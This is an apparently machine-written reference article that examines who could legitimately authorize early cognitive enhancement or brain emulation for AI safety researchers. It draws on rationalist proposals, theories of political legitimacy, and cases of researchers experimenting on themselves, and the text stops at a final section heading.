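# Who could legitimately authorize first access to enhancement for AI safety researchers

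## What would have to be authorized, and who has proposed it?

AI alignment is the work of giving advanced AI systems the goals their makers intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for a system much more capable than the people building it, and some alignment researchers suspect the problem is too hard for them to solve.

Several people who worry about the safety of advanced AI have proposed making some humans smarter first and leaving the problem to them. This could be done through enhancement, meant to raise a healthy person's cognitive ability well above its present level, or through emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain (often called an upload) detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Safety researchers, who already work on making advanced AI safe, are the obvious candidates to go first. No strong enhancement for adults exists, and no one has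 emulated a human brain. But whoever eventually offers either will need permission, and it is unclear who could legitimately give it.

### What the proposers have written

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could not themselves tell whether they had found real knowledge. They suggest that people a step or two smarter than Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they are rationalizing and stop expecting ideas to work when they won't.

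Yudkowsky and Soares propose a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" to help steer the planet through the arrival of superintelligence. They say the members should start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence only slowly, and work in "a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives". They grant that people may reasonably fear a power grab, but think the problem is still easier than aligning a machine, because an enhanced human keeps the brain architecture and emotions of other humans.

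*Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023) is an earlier and more practical text. Denecke and Korpan posted it under the names GeneSmith and kman on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. Their plan is to "make alignment researchers smarter, then kindly ask those researchers to solve alignment". They would edit genes in the brain cells of living adults, after first testing large numbers of edits in cell culture, then in mice, then in cows. They chose cows because good genetic scores exist for milk production, so a change in milk would show whether editing a grown animal has any effect. Trials on chimpanzees would follow or run in parallel, and then trials on people with a serious brain condition such as depression or Alzheimer's disease. If none of those patients died or fell seriously ill, trials for intelligence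 would begin. Denecke and Korpan still expected direct work on alignment to matter more.

Other authors propose speeding researchers up without changing their abilities. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) is a dialogue between the researcher known as davidad, Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and a host posting as jacobjacob. The host sees the appeal in running alignment researchers faster as emulations, with the hope that a mind copied from a human is easier to trust than a language model. The rest of the dialogue is almost entirely about engineering. When asked to imagine himself as General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, with a billion dollars to spend, davidad listed microscopes, lab-grown brain tissue and finishing the upload of a worm.

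In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth treats emulation as an alignment plan in its own right. He argues that a faster copy of a person would typically care at least a little about the original, making it a plausible example of a more capable mind aligned with a less capable one. He would try to build such a copy by training a model to imitate a person, guided by recordings from that person's brain. If the more dangerous kinds of AI research stopped, emulated researchers could do alignment work at perhaps 100 times today's speed.

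In an online exchange in October 2025, Wei Dai worried, among other things, that hand-picked candidates would not represent humanity. He asked Wyeth why the first uploads would bother to upload anyone else once they held power. Wyeth answered that he could not guarantee his own place but would fight for it. He said that once uploaded, he would probably bring in many rationalists (members of the community around LessWrong) in the second batch, and that he would not make himself sole ruler. Few statements in this literature are so concrete about who would get access, and in this one the first people uploaded would choose the second batch.

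### Adults now or children later

Denecke and Korpan's essay and the emulation plans concern adults, most of whom already do the research. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, puts most of his hope in engineering the genome a baby starts with. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he sets a target of many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He writes of the genome route, "This is the way that will work". The drawbacks he lists are that the baby has to grow up, that it cannot consent, and that the politics would be more contentious than for any other route.

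In a November 2025 essay, the blogger beren estimated that the reproductive technology would take 15 to 30 years to become widely usable and that the first children would need at least another 20 years before they could contribute to science. Adding the time they would then need to solve anything brings the total to 40 to 50 years at full speed.

Only a route that works on adults can give safety researchers first access, meaning a place among the first recipients before a treatment is open to others. A child born from an edited embryo is not a safety researcher and may never want to become one. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), Benson-Tilsen describes this technology as parents making genomic choices for their future children, which leaves no places to reserve for a profession.

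Yudkowsky and Soares are unclear about whether they mean engineering children or enhancing adults. "Genetically engineered supergeniuses" seems to mean children, while "upgraded researchers," later in the same text, seems to mean adults. Their page for people who want to help, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, lists reading on both.

### The routes in late 2026

The mildest methods are drugs and stimulation of the brain from outside the skull with magnetic fields or ultrasound. Healthy people can already try some of them. Benson-Tilsen dismisses nearly all of them as "weaksauce", arguing that stimulation might remove an inhibition but probably will not raise the limit of what a person can work out. Bolder ideas include drugs that would make brain cells grow more branches or insulate their connections better. *Overview of (Some) Biotech-Based Adult Intelligence Amplification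 Approaches* (2025), a sympathetic survey, concedes that nobody has robust estimates of how much these would add.

Brain implants read signals from neurons through electrodes and pass them to a computer or, in principle, to another part of the brain. Neuralink announced in November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's work so far, that the aim is to let people with paralysis control digital devices, and that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant. Enhancement would require far more capable implants. Benson-Tilsen estimated in 2024 that a major effect on problem-solving would probably take over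 a million connections. Implants at the time offered fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes killed more neurons than they recorded.

Somatic editing changes genes in a living person's cells without passing the change to descendants. Denecke and Korpan start from an estimate that between 10,000 and 24,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, each by about 0.2 IQ points. They then adjust for editing an adult brain, where about half the edits would succeed in an average cell and each would have about half the effect it has in an embryo. Gene editors can reach 90% of the variants, 98% of the variants are in places where editing is reasonably safe, and stray edits would reduce the benefit by another 5%. Multiplied together, these factors leave about 21% of the effect the same edits would have in an embryo.

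Even so, Denecke and Korpan thought a gain of over 100 IQ points plausible if they could make 2,500 edits and had genetic data from three million people who had taken a test. Those are large assumptions, and the most edits they could find made across different genes in one cell was 31, in a laboratory cell line that is unusually easy to edit. They gave themselves a 10% chance of having something ready for human testing within five years, by the end of 2028. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling is far lower, at two or three standard deviations (30 to 45 IQ points), and in April 2026 he was still asking whether anyone had a good way to get the editors into the brain.

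Heritable editing changes genes in embryos, eggs or sperm, so the change passes to descendants. Beren's November 2025 survey found that scientists had grown eggs and sperm from other cells in mice but not in humans, and that making many edits at once remained unreliable. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is giving an engineered cell the chemical markings on its DNA that healthy development needs.

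Emulation is the most expensive route. In the 2023 dialogue, the host estimated that the whole project would take 15 years and cost around $500 billion. By the dialogue's arithmetic, the microscopes alone would cost about $120 billion. The human brain and spinal cord fill about 1,400 cubic centimetres, and the favoured method swells the tissue elevenfold in each direction so that microscopes can see its connections, leaving about 1.9 cubic metres to image. One microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so finishing in ten years would take some 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each. A faster X-ray method might cut the imaging cost to $3 billion, but only if a brain cell's chemistry can be inferred from its shape.

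At that time, people had been trying to upload a worm for more than ten years and had not finished. The participants also noted that a first human upload might be unable to form new memories, a serious handicap in a researcher. The method slices the brain before scanning it, so the person it copies could not survive. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview thought him too pessimistic and cited a forecasting market that gave brain emulation a 48% chance by 2039. Another commenter objected that this market is weak evidence about anything a year or more away, because its users have strong incentives to bet on short-term questions instead.

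### The case for researchers going first

Denecke and Korpan write that everyone's life depends on whether "a few hundred engineers and mathematicians" can work out how to control AI. If so, enhancing those people would do more good than enhancing almost anyone else, and they already know the problem. Benson-Tilsen argues more generally in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that more intelligence would probably make humanity safer from extinction. Hardly anyone believes that less intelligence would make us safer, and it would be an odd coincidence if the present level were the safest.

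Enhancement may come too late to help with AI safety. *We have to Upgrade* (2023), a post in favour of brain-computer interfaces, guessed that upgrading humans would take about 15 years and that humans would keep control of AI for about six. One reply put the chance of an upgrade within 15 years at essentially zero. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* discusses the same worry about engineered children and accepts that it is partly right. This worry is also the usual reason for proposing to enhance adults instead.

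Yudkowsky and Soares do not dispute it either. Their page *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* opens with the answer "No", and their longer supplement says that a large number of upgraded researchers would need years or decades after a shutdown of frontier AI development. Lack of time is therefore a weak reason to skip the usual approvals, because by the proposers' own account enhanced researchers probably could not finish the job without that time. The plan might work only if somebody has already halted AI development, and in that case there would be time to ask the public.

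### Four decisions about twenty places

Suppose a treatment raises an adult's ability far above its present level but carries a real risk of brain injury. The clinic has twenty places, and two hundred safety researchers are willing to take one. Four separate things would need approval.

One decision is whether anyone may perform the intervention on a person at all. The volunteers are healthy, so the risk of injury can't be justified by the need to treat an illness. Regulators have little experience with that trade-off. A gene-therapy advocate interviewed by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, remarked that approval comes more easily for a rare disease. Denecke and Korpan's order of trials follows the same logic by putting patients before researchers. Approving the intervention would allow any suitable adult to take the risk, whether a chess player or a safety researcher.

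Priority is the question of whether safety researchers may go before everyone else. Benson-Tilsen's argument about intelligence and extinction does not settle it, because it favours smarter people in general. The proposers' own arguments also support other candidates. On their page for people who want to help, Yudkowsky and Soares say that smarter people would also be better at designing treaties and government policies on AI, and that faster medical progress would weaken the excuse for rushing. A treaty negotiator or a cancer biologist could cite this when applying for early access.

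Someone then has to make the selection, turning away 180 of the two hundred, and each plausible criterion would yield a different twenty. The best mathematicians may not be the people whose brains would tolerate the treatment best, and neither group is necessarily the kindest. Yudkowsky and Soares stress kindness. They think humans have some chance of telling which very clever people are good and which are "somewhat sociopathic", but they do not say which humans would judge. Any rule could also give the places to the staff of one company or the members of one circle of friends, as Wyeth's second batch would.

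The last decision is about role, or what the twenty may do after enhancement. Denecke and Korpan would "kindly ask" them to solve alignment, which leaves them free to refuse or to sell their new abilities to the highest bidder. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a much larger job, for a group "tasked with creating superintelligence". Many practical questions fall between these two positions, such as whether the twenty may see a developer's unreleased models, whether they must publish, and whether anyone can overrule them.

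The proposers and their critics disagree most about how well aligned humans are. Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned". Beren replies that humans are a bad case for alignment because they want power and status, power tends to corrupt them, and nobody can read their thoughts, restore an earlier version of them or test a thousand copies. He is writing about engineered populations in the millions, on whom everyone else would come to depend, so his argument applies somewhat less strongly to twenty people in an institute. It applies just as strongly if those twenty are to decide when and how to build a superintelligence.

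A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. A medical regulator could license the treatment, and all twenty places could still go to people with no interest in AI. A legislature could reserve the places for safety researchers, and the company that owns the clinic could then fill them with its own employees. Even a lottery that all two hundred accepted as fair would not give the winners the right to make decisions for people who had never heard of it.

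These decisions depend on one another, so it is easy to forget that they are separate. Suppose a reviewer accepts the risk of brain injury because enhancing the twenty will make everyone safer. That benefit requires that safety researchers get the places, that the right ones are chosen, and that they then do the promised work. By approving the intervention on this basis, the reviewer has assumed the answers to three further questions that may be someone else's to decide.

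The four are even harder to keep separate with emulation. A clinic with twenty places has a natural limit, but software can be copied, so there would be only twenty emulations if somebody enforced that number. Wyeth's remark about the second batch shows a role becoming the power to select. Benson-Tilsen adds that a half-successful emulation project could be a major advance in AI. In that case, permission to scan a volunteer would also permit the kind of development that the plan was supposed to make safe.

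The proposers have written very little about who should give any of these permissions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that "humanity" should proceed carefully, and they would leave the argument over whether augmentation should be illegal or subsidized until the immediate danger from AI has passed. They invite policymakers who want "innovation-positive" regulation to get in touch. In Denecke and Korpan's sequence, moving to the next stage depends only on experimental results. Wyeth mentions choosing the first uploads carefully and establishing regulations, but names no regulator. These sources are blog posts, forum comments and a book's supplement, so they can't be expected to include a draft statute, but they do cover details such as the price of plasmids and the number of microscopes.

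Benson-Tilsen goes furthest. In his 2026 post, written as an adviser to a fund that pays for enhancement research, he says that a project that failed to work through the implications with regulators, scientists and society at large could rightly count as a defection against humanity. He lists "What process should society use to decide this?" among the topics he would like to see studied, but suspects that such questions are hard to investigate productively until the technology is closer. He is probably right about the intervention, since nobody can weigh a risk of brain injury without knowing its size. Priority and role depend much less on laboratory results, so people can debate them now.

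## What makes an authorizer legitimate?

Legitimacy, as most philosophers use the word, is the right to make a decision that other people have reason to accept. If a company owns the clinic with the twenty places, its director has the power to decide who gets treated, because she controls the building and pays the surgeons. If a regulator has licensed the treatment, she also has legal authority to offer it. Polls might show that most people trust her, but she may still have no right to decide that safety researchers go first.

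The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean only people's belief that an authority is legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he thought people may accept a regime because it is old, because they have faith in its rulers or because they trust its legality. This belief matters in practice because, as Buchanan and Keohane point out in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), international bodies thrive only if democratic publics view them as legitimate. But a director could win that belief through charm without deserving it, and a careful committee would lack it if nobody had heard of the committee.

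A legitimate decision can be wrong. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, an article on public health ethics, gives the example of a fair trial, whose "not guilty" verdict people can accept even if they think the jury made a mistake. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has a reason to keep them whether or not each rule is a good one. Buchanan and Keohane call this kind of reason content-independent. Similarly, a cancer biologist who thinks the twenty places should have gone to cancer biologists would have some reason to put up with a legitimate decision against her.

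*Authority* (2004), an entry in the Stanford encyclopedia, distinguishes a duty to obey an authority from the weaker duty not to interfere with it, and notes that the duty to obey is much more contentious. Most people outside the clinic would only have to wait their turn and leave the patients alone. An authorizer of first access therefore needs a more limited right than the one a government claims, at least until the twenty patients start giving other people instructions.

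The same entry distinguishes a theoretical authority, whose judgment is a reason to believe something, from a practical authority, whose directive is a reason to do something. A doctor making a diagnosis is a theoretical authority, and so is an alignment researcher judging which problems matter most. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a theoretical authority to become a practical one.

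### Raz: authority as a service

Knowledge plays a large part in the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of legitimate authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes the puzzle as how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. He had set out his solution, the service conception, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Its central idea, the normal justification thesis, is that Ann has authority over Ben if Ben would probably act better on the reasons he already has by treating Ann's instructions as binding than by working out for himself what to do.

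A further claim, the dependence thesis, is that Ann's instructions must rest on reasons that apply to Ben anyway, so she cannot justify them by her own convenience. Another, the pre-emption thesis, is that her instruction replaces some of Ben's reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. A hiker who follows her guide only when the guide's route matches her own guess about avalanches gets no benefit from having a guide.

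Raz also makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. For example, even if a computer picked better spouses than people do, that would not give it the right to arrange marriages.

The usual complaint about Raz's account is that it leaves out any relationship between the ruler and the ruled. An occupying power could write better tax and traffic laws than the local parliament, get people to follow them, and would then seem to meet Raz's test for legitimacy. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the normal justification thesis does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. Raz considered in his later article whether consent or membership of a community might supply this relationship. The complaint seems right about governments, but it is less damaging for a narrow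 technical question that few people would want to put to a vote, such as how much of a drug a volunteer's brain can tolerate.

### Estlund: "what makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better. He denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule. He calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy and responds, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, whereas most people have never consented to their government, so the medical case is not a counterexample.

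Estlund requires that authority have a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. He leaves the full list of disqualified views open, but it would include crazy and vicious ones, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule others, and objections based on those views don't count. A view can be mistaken and still qualify. Estlund writes that even if the pope has a direct line to God's will, it does not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

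Fairness alone is not enough to make a procedure legitimate. A coin flip is fair, since everyone equally has no chance of changing the outcome, and it costs far less than an election. Nobody would accept government by coin flip, so Estlund concludes that people also expect a procedure to have some tendency to get things right. He uses the jury as his model. Jurors sometimes convict the innocent, but a jailer may not free a prisoner on his own judgment, because evidence and cross-examination make the verdict much better than random. Democratic laws can bind people in the same way, within limits, even when the laws are unjust. Estlund adds that citizens don't need to have consented, because it would be wrong for them to refuse if asked.

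Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each voter is slightly more likely than not to be right on a yes-or-no question, and voters err independently, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. If 1,000 voters each have a 51% chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right is about 73%, though Estlund, who uses this example, calls a correct result almost certain. With 10,000 voters, it rises to about 98%. Estlund does not rely on the theorem, because voters who share a prejudice can easily be right less than half the time.

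The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's requirement comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. The objection has some force, because whoever decides which views to disqualify has a good deal of control over the result. A safety researcher might be tempted to disqualify people who don't take AI risk seriously, but that would violate Estlund's own standard, because such people are neither crazy nor vicious.

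### The twenty places under each theory

Suppose a panel of brain surgeons and senior alignment researchers would fill the twenty places better than anyone else. Nobody elected the panel, and its only credential is expertise.

Raz and Estlund could both accept the panel's authority to select applicants. Most of the two hundred applicants want the places to go to people who will survive the treatment and do good work afterwards, but each is a poor judge of their own case. An applicant will probably serve that aim better by accepting the panel's ranking than by lobbying for a place, so the panel meets Raz's test. Estlund could accept the ranking if the applicants agreed to it when they applied. Neither theory would allow the panel to force an applicant to have the operation. Estlund's doctor needs the patient's consent, and the decision whether to risk one's own brain plausibly falls under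 Raz's exception.

Raz's and Estlund's tests give different answers about priority. Suppose the panel announces that safety researchers will go before everyone else. A cancer biologist also has reason to want AI not to kill her. If the panel is right that enhancing safety researchers is the best protection, she acts better on that reason by letting them go first, so by Raz's test the ruling can bind her even if she thinks it is nonsense. Estlund would let her ask what gives the panel authority over her. She may think it exaggerates the danger, or suspect that people who have spent their careers on alignment overrate its importance. Even if she is mistaken, her view is qualified in Estlund's sense, so it defeats a claim to authority that rests on expertise alone. A board that a legislature set up after open debate might make the same ruling with less expertise and still bind her.

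Raz's and Estlund's theories also differ on what follows if enhancement works. The twenty will become better judges of many things and will pass Raz's test more easily as they improve, so on his theory the treatment could give them authority over other people that they did not have before. Under Estlund's requirement, their position may become harder to justify. If even today's alignment researchers are like alchemists, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, the general public would have little chance of checking what twenty far cleverer people told them.

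Raz's theory does not yet help the panel much either. It requires the panel to be reliable, and being confident is not enough. Nobody has strongly enhanced an adult, so no panel has a record of picking people who turned out well.

### The affected and the subjected

Democratic theories give people an equal say, but theorists disagree about which people. *Who Should Decide?* (Valentini, 2024) sets out the two leading answers. Under the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should have a say in it, and nobody else should. Under the all-subjected principle, the say belongs to everyone subject to the decision, usually the people a law binds.

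The people bound by an authorization can be a much smaller group than the people affected by it. If one country passes a law reserving early enhancement for safety researchers, the law binds that country's clinics and residents. But if twenty enhanced researchers then help build a superintelligence, the decision affects everybody alive, including people in countries with no clinic and no AI industry. If the question is only whether a consenting adult may have the treatment, the people affected are mainly the volunteers and their families.

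The all-affected principle would give a say to everyone a decision affects, but nobody knows who they are until the decision is made. The political theorist Robert Goodin therefore reads the principle expansively and would give a vote to practically everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then cannot draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. It adds that if a say rests on having interests at stake, it is not obvious why everyone's say should be equal. A volunteer who might lose the ability to speak has more at stake in the surgery than a stranger does.

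The all-subjected principle is easier to administer, but it leaves out foreigners whose lives would depend on what the twenty did. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds neither principle satisfactory. He argues that theorists can't settle who decides without also settling where the decision applies and which issues belong on the agenda. *Proximity Principle Adieu* similarly argues that both principles concern who should vote on matters that people ought to settle by voting, and that other principles have to determine which matters those are.

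That last point allows a more modest demand than a world referendum. People affected by a decision may be entitled to an explanation from the decision-maker, or to a way of removing her, even where nobody can organize a vote.

### Standards for bodies that nobody elects

Buchanan and Keohane tried to define what should make institutions like the World Trade Organization legitimate. They reject global democracy as a requirement because no worldwide public or political structure exists that could support it. They also think that an institution normally needs the continuing consent of democratic states, but that state consent alone is insufficient.

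Buchanan and Keohane add three conditions on how the institution behaves. It must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do much better. Its conduct must roughly match its stated goals and procedures. Outsiders often can't check these things directly, so the institution must also release usable information, justify its more controversial policies in public and let outside critics challenge even its goals. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that won't do this with a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car.

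"The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" divides accountability into three parts: standards, information about whether someone has met them, and the ability to impose a penalty. It notes that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. A clinic that enhanced twenty AI safety researchers could likewise send its investors a full report every month without being accountable to any of the people whose future depends on those researchers.

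*The politics of legitimacy* (2010), a critical analysis of Buchanan and Keohane's standard, describes a widening gap between the power of international institutions and the justification of their right to govern. Buchanan and Keohane narrow that gap partly by requiring less than democracy. They state that, for now, legitimacy does not require everyone affected to take part in evaluating an institution. They also rely heavily on criticism leading to later revision. That suits a trade body that makes rules for decades better than it suits first access, where a few early choices could put the twenty beyond anyone's control before critics had reported.

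Norman Daniels and James Sabin worked on a problem closer to the clinic's, that of who should receive limited health care. People disagree about whether to favour the sickest patients or those who would benefit most. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, the premise of Daniels and Sabin's framework is that fair processes are easier to agree on than principles. The framework, accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions, which *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* explains in a study of a Ugandan hospital:

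- Publicity: the public can find out both the decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people can agree are relevant in the context.
- Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-maker can revise it in the light of what they say.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

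The clinic could adopt all four now. It would publish its criteria and drop any, such as friendship with the founder, that it could not defend to a fair-minded stranger. A rejected applicant could appeal her score to someone with the power to change it.

Following these steps may not select the right twenty. In *Justice and procedure*, Rid asks how they are supposed to produce fair limits on care, rather than limits that have merely been explained. The framework also presupposes a decision-maker. Daniels and Sabin tell hospitals and insurers, which already have budgets and patients, how to make decisions. Nobody yet has the job of allocating enhancement, so the four conditions alone cannot show who should have that job.

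*Who decides who goes first?* (2025), an article on allocating health care between patients, first works out what a fair and legitimate decision requires, then chooses the decision-maker by their ability to meet those requirements. The same order makes sense for first access to enhancement.

### Judging one's own cause

A legal maxim holds that no one should be judge in their own cause. A Roman imperial decree of 376 AD contained a version of it, and English courts have applied it strictly. In 1852 the House of Lords held that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, should not have decided a case involving a canal company in which he owned shares. Nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him, but the financial interest alone was enough to disqualify him.

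By that standard, applicants for the twenty places, however honest, and shareholders who will profit if a famous researcher gets in may not help choose who gets the places. The maxim restricts only who decides, so interested people may still give evidence and argue their case, as the parties to a lawsuit do. An applicant who knows more about alignment than anyone else can tell the judges what the work requires before they deliberate without her.

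The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule thinks lawyers take the maxim against judging one's own case too far. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012) calls it "a misleading half-truth", because public law often lets officials and institutions rule on their own powers or membership. His examples include legislators' control over their own salaries and over the expulsion of members. Impartiality also has drawbacks, including a loss of expertise, since the people who know a subject best often have a stake in it. Vermeule's examples show that a legal system can tolerate some self-judging, though a legislature that expels a member still answers to voters.

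*The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) describes an exception that lets American judges hear a case despite an interest in the outcome, if virtually every available judge shares that interest and no one could otherwise hear the case. Similarly, everyone has an interest in surviving AI, so that interest cannot disqualify anyone from deciding about first access. A panel of applicants could not claim this exception, however, because plenty of competent people are not seeking one of the twenty places.

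### Six tests

These theories disagree too deeply to combine into one, but they suggest a fairly short list of things a good authorizer would have. The six tests below are this reference's own synthesis and don't appear as a set in any of the works above.

1. Legal power. The law must allow the authorizer to make the decision. Buchanan and Keohane show that legality is not enough for legitimacy. But an authorizer who breaks a democratic law overrides the procedure that, on Estlund's account, gives the law its force.
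2. Answerability to those affected. People who bear the consequences, or someone acting for them, must be able to get information and impose a penalty. This comes from the all-affected principle and from Buchanan and Keohane's point about the World Bank's donors. It stops short of requiring that everyone affected has a vote.
3. Independence from those who gain. Nobody who stands to receive a place, or to profit from who receives one, should make the decision. This is the maxim about one's own cause, with the exception for interests that everybody shares.
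4. Competence. Raz's theory depends on it, and Estlund needs a procedure that does better than a coin. For the intervention it means medical knowledge. For role it means some grasp of what very capable people could do with access to advanced AI.
5. Public reasons with appeal. The authorizer must publish relevant reasons and allow a challenge that could change the result, as Daniels and Sabin require.
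6. The ability to enforce and reverse. Daniels and Sabin supply enforcement, and Buchanan and Keohane insist that institutions be open to revision. An authorizer who permits twenty places must be able to prevent a twenty-first, and to withdraw the twenty's access to a developer's models if things go badly. No one may be able to reverse the enhancement itself.

Estlund's requirement of acceptability to all qualified points of view bears on several of the six tests, but it is not a separate test because nobody could survey every such view. For example, a sceptic about AI risk has better reason to accept a ruling if the people who made it had nothing to gain, explained their reasoning and could lose their jobs over it.

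The tests can conflict. Requiring independence may make an authorizer less competent, as Vermeule warns, because many of the people who understand alignment best would want early access themselves. An authorizer answerable to millions of people may struggle to act quickly or keep medical records private.

Buchanan and Keohane treat their conditions on conduct as what the philosopher John Rawls called counting principles: the more of them an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. The six tests work best the same way, except that an authorizer with no legal power can only recommend. The importance of each test also varies across the four decisions. Competence matters most for intervention, where a mistake could injure the volunteer, and independence matters most for selection, where favouritism is easiest. Answerability matters more for priority and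 role, because those decisions affect people who never applied to the clinic.

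## Is a volunteer's own consent enough?

If the twenty places go to adults who understand and accept the danger, their consent might be all the permission the clinic needs. Most people already think a competent adult may refuse surgery or climb a dangerous mountain, and Raz's exception for choices people should make for themselves also favors letting volunteers decide.

### The right to change one's own body

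The best-known defence of this view is Anders Sandberg's *Morphological Freedom* (2013), first given as a talk in 2001. It starts from the rights to life and to seek happiness. People seek happiness in different ways, so they need freedom to act. Nobody is free while someone else controls her body, so freedom requires a right to one's own body. If what a person wants from life requires a different body, these rights together allow her to change it. Sandberg calls this morphological freedom. He applies it to the brain as well, arguing that forbidding a change to the brain also forbids the mental states it would have made possible.

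The same right lets people refuse to change, and Sandberg thinks this may be the most compelling reason to recognize it. He imagines a cost-conscious health official who pushes disabled people to accept cures they don't want. Safety researchers might need similar protection if their colleagues came to regard enhancement as part of the job.

Morphological freedom is a negative right, which means that others may not stop the volunteer but don't have to help her. Sandberg also limits his argument to informed, consenting adults and leaves out deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems. In a later chapter, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, he adds that if the right rests on autonomy, it can't cover changes that undermine autonomy. Nobody knows whether a treatment strong enough to add 100 IQ points would also change a person's motives. The argument therefore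 supports small, well-understood changes better than the large ones the proposers want.

### Researchers who went first

Scientists were experimenting on themselves long before anyone called it morphological freedom. In a 2012 survey, the physician Allen Weisse counted 465 cases over about two centuries. The results supported the experimenter's hypothesis in 89% of them, according to Futterman in Discover magazine. *Self-censorship* (Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025), an article on whether journals should publish such work, reports that Weisse identified eight scientists who died as a direct result. That is fewer than one death per 50 cases, but the true rate may be higher, since people are more likely to write up an experiment that worked.

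One of the eight was Jesse Lazear, a member of the commission that identified mosquitoes as the carriers of yellow fever in 1900. Many early self-experimenters had no ethics committee to ask. In 1929 Werner Forssmann threaded a catheter from a vein in his arm into his own heart and took an X-ray to prove it. His employer dismissed him, as *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* recounts, and he shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1956. Barry Marshall swallowed *Helicobacter pylori* in 1984 to show that the bacterium plays a part in stomach ulcers. He developed stomach inflammation, treated it with antibiotics, and also went on to win a Nobel Prize.

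*Self-Experiment Rebooted* (2026) warns that "heroic" cases like these can distort the debate. They are also a poor guide to enhancement, because Marshall knew of a treatment for the infection he gave himself, but nobody has one for a brain edit that goes wrong.

Phil Kennedy, a neurologist in Atlanta, came much closer to what safety researchers would be doing. He had spent decades developing a brain electrode, hoping to restore speech to people who were paralysed and mute. Chapman (2016), in *This Atlanta Neuroscientist Traveled to Belize and Cut Into His Own Brain*, reports that the FDA would no longer allow the electrodes to be implanted in people unless Kennedy supplied more safety data. He had also run out of funding. In 2014 he paid $30,000 to have the only neurosurgeon in Belize implant them in his own healthy brain.

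*Slow Firing Single Units Are Essential for Optimal Decoding of Silent Speech* (Ganesh, Cervantes and Kennedy, 2022) reports that the Belize Committee on Human Experimentation approved Kennedy's implantation and that a committee at his own company approved the study. A company's committee is hardly independent of its founder, and Kennedy had gone to Belize after his own country's regulator turned him down.

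His brain swelled dangerously during the operation, and he woke up temporarily unable to speak. The wound would not heal fully, so surgeons removed the transmitter after a few months, though the electrodes are still in his brain. He had completed three of his seven research goals before the removal.

The recordings did produce a useful finding, though it comes from one man and a 4.5-second session. Using signals from 23 individual neurons, software was 96.4% accurate at identifying the speech sounds that Kennedy was saying silently. Accuracy fell to 64.3% without the fastest-firing neurons and to 80% without the slow ones, which suggests that designers of speech implants should not ignore the slow ones.

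The neuroethicist Laura Specker Sullivan told Chapman that research like this on healthy people isn't ethical, given the risk. She had some sympathy for Kennedy, who had few other options, but thought his decision showed impatience. Both concerns would apply to the clinic, since all twenty of its patients would be healthy and most would be in a hurry.

In 2020, scientists in the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative made a nasal Covid vaccine and took it themselves without first asking the FDA or an ethics board. They had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether the vaccine prevented infection. Pugh and colleagues report a concern that the vaccine would give users "false reassurance". People who wrongly think they are immune may take fewer precautions and infect others. An enhanced researcher who overrated her new judgment could similarly harm others, possibly far more seriously.

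### What ethics rules require

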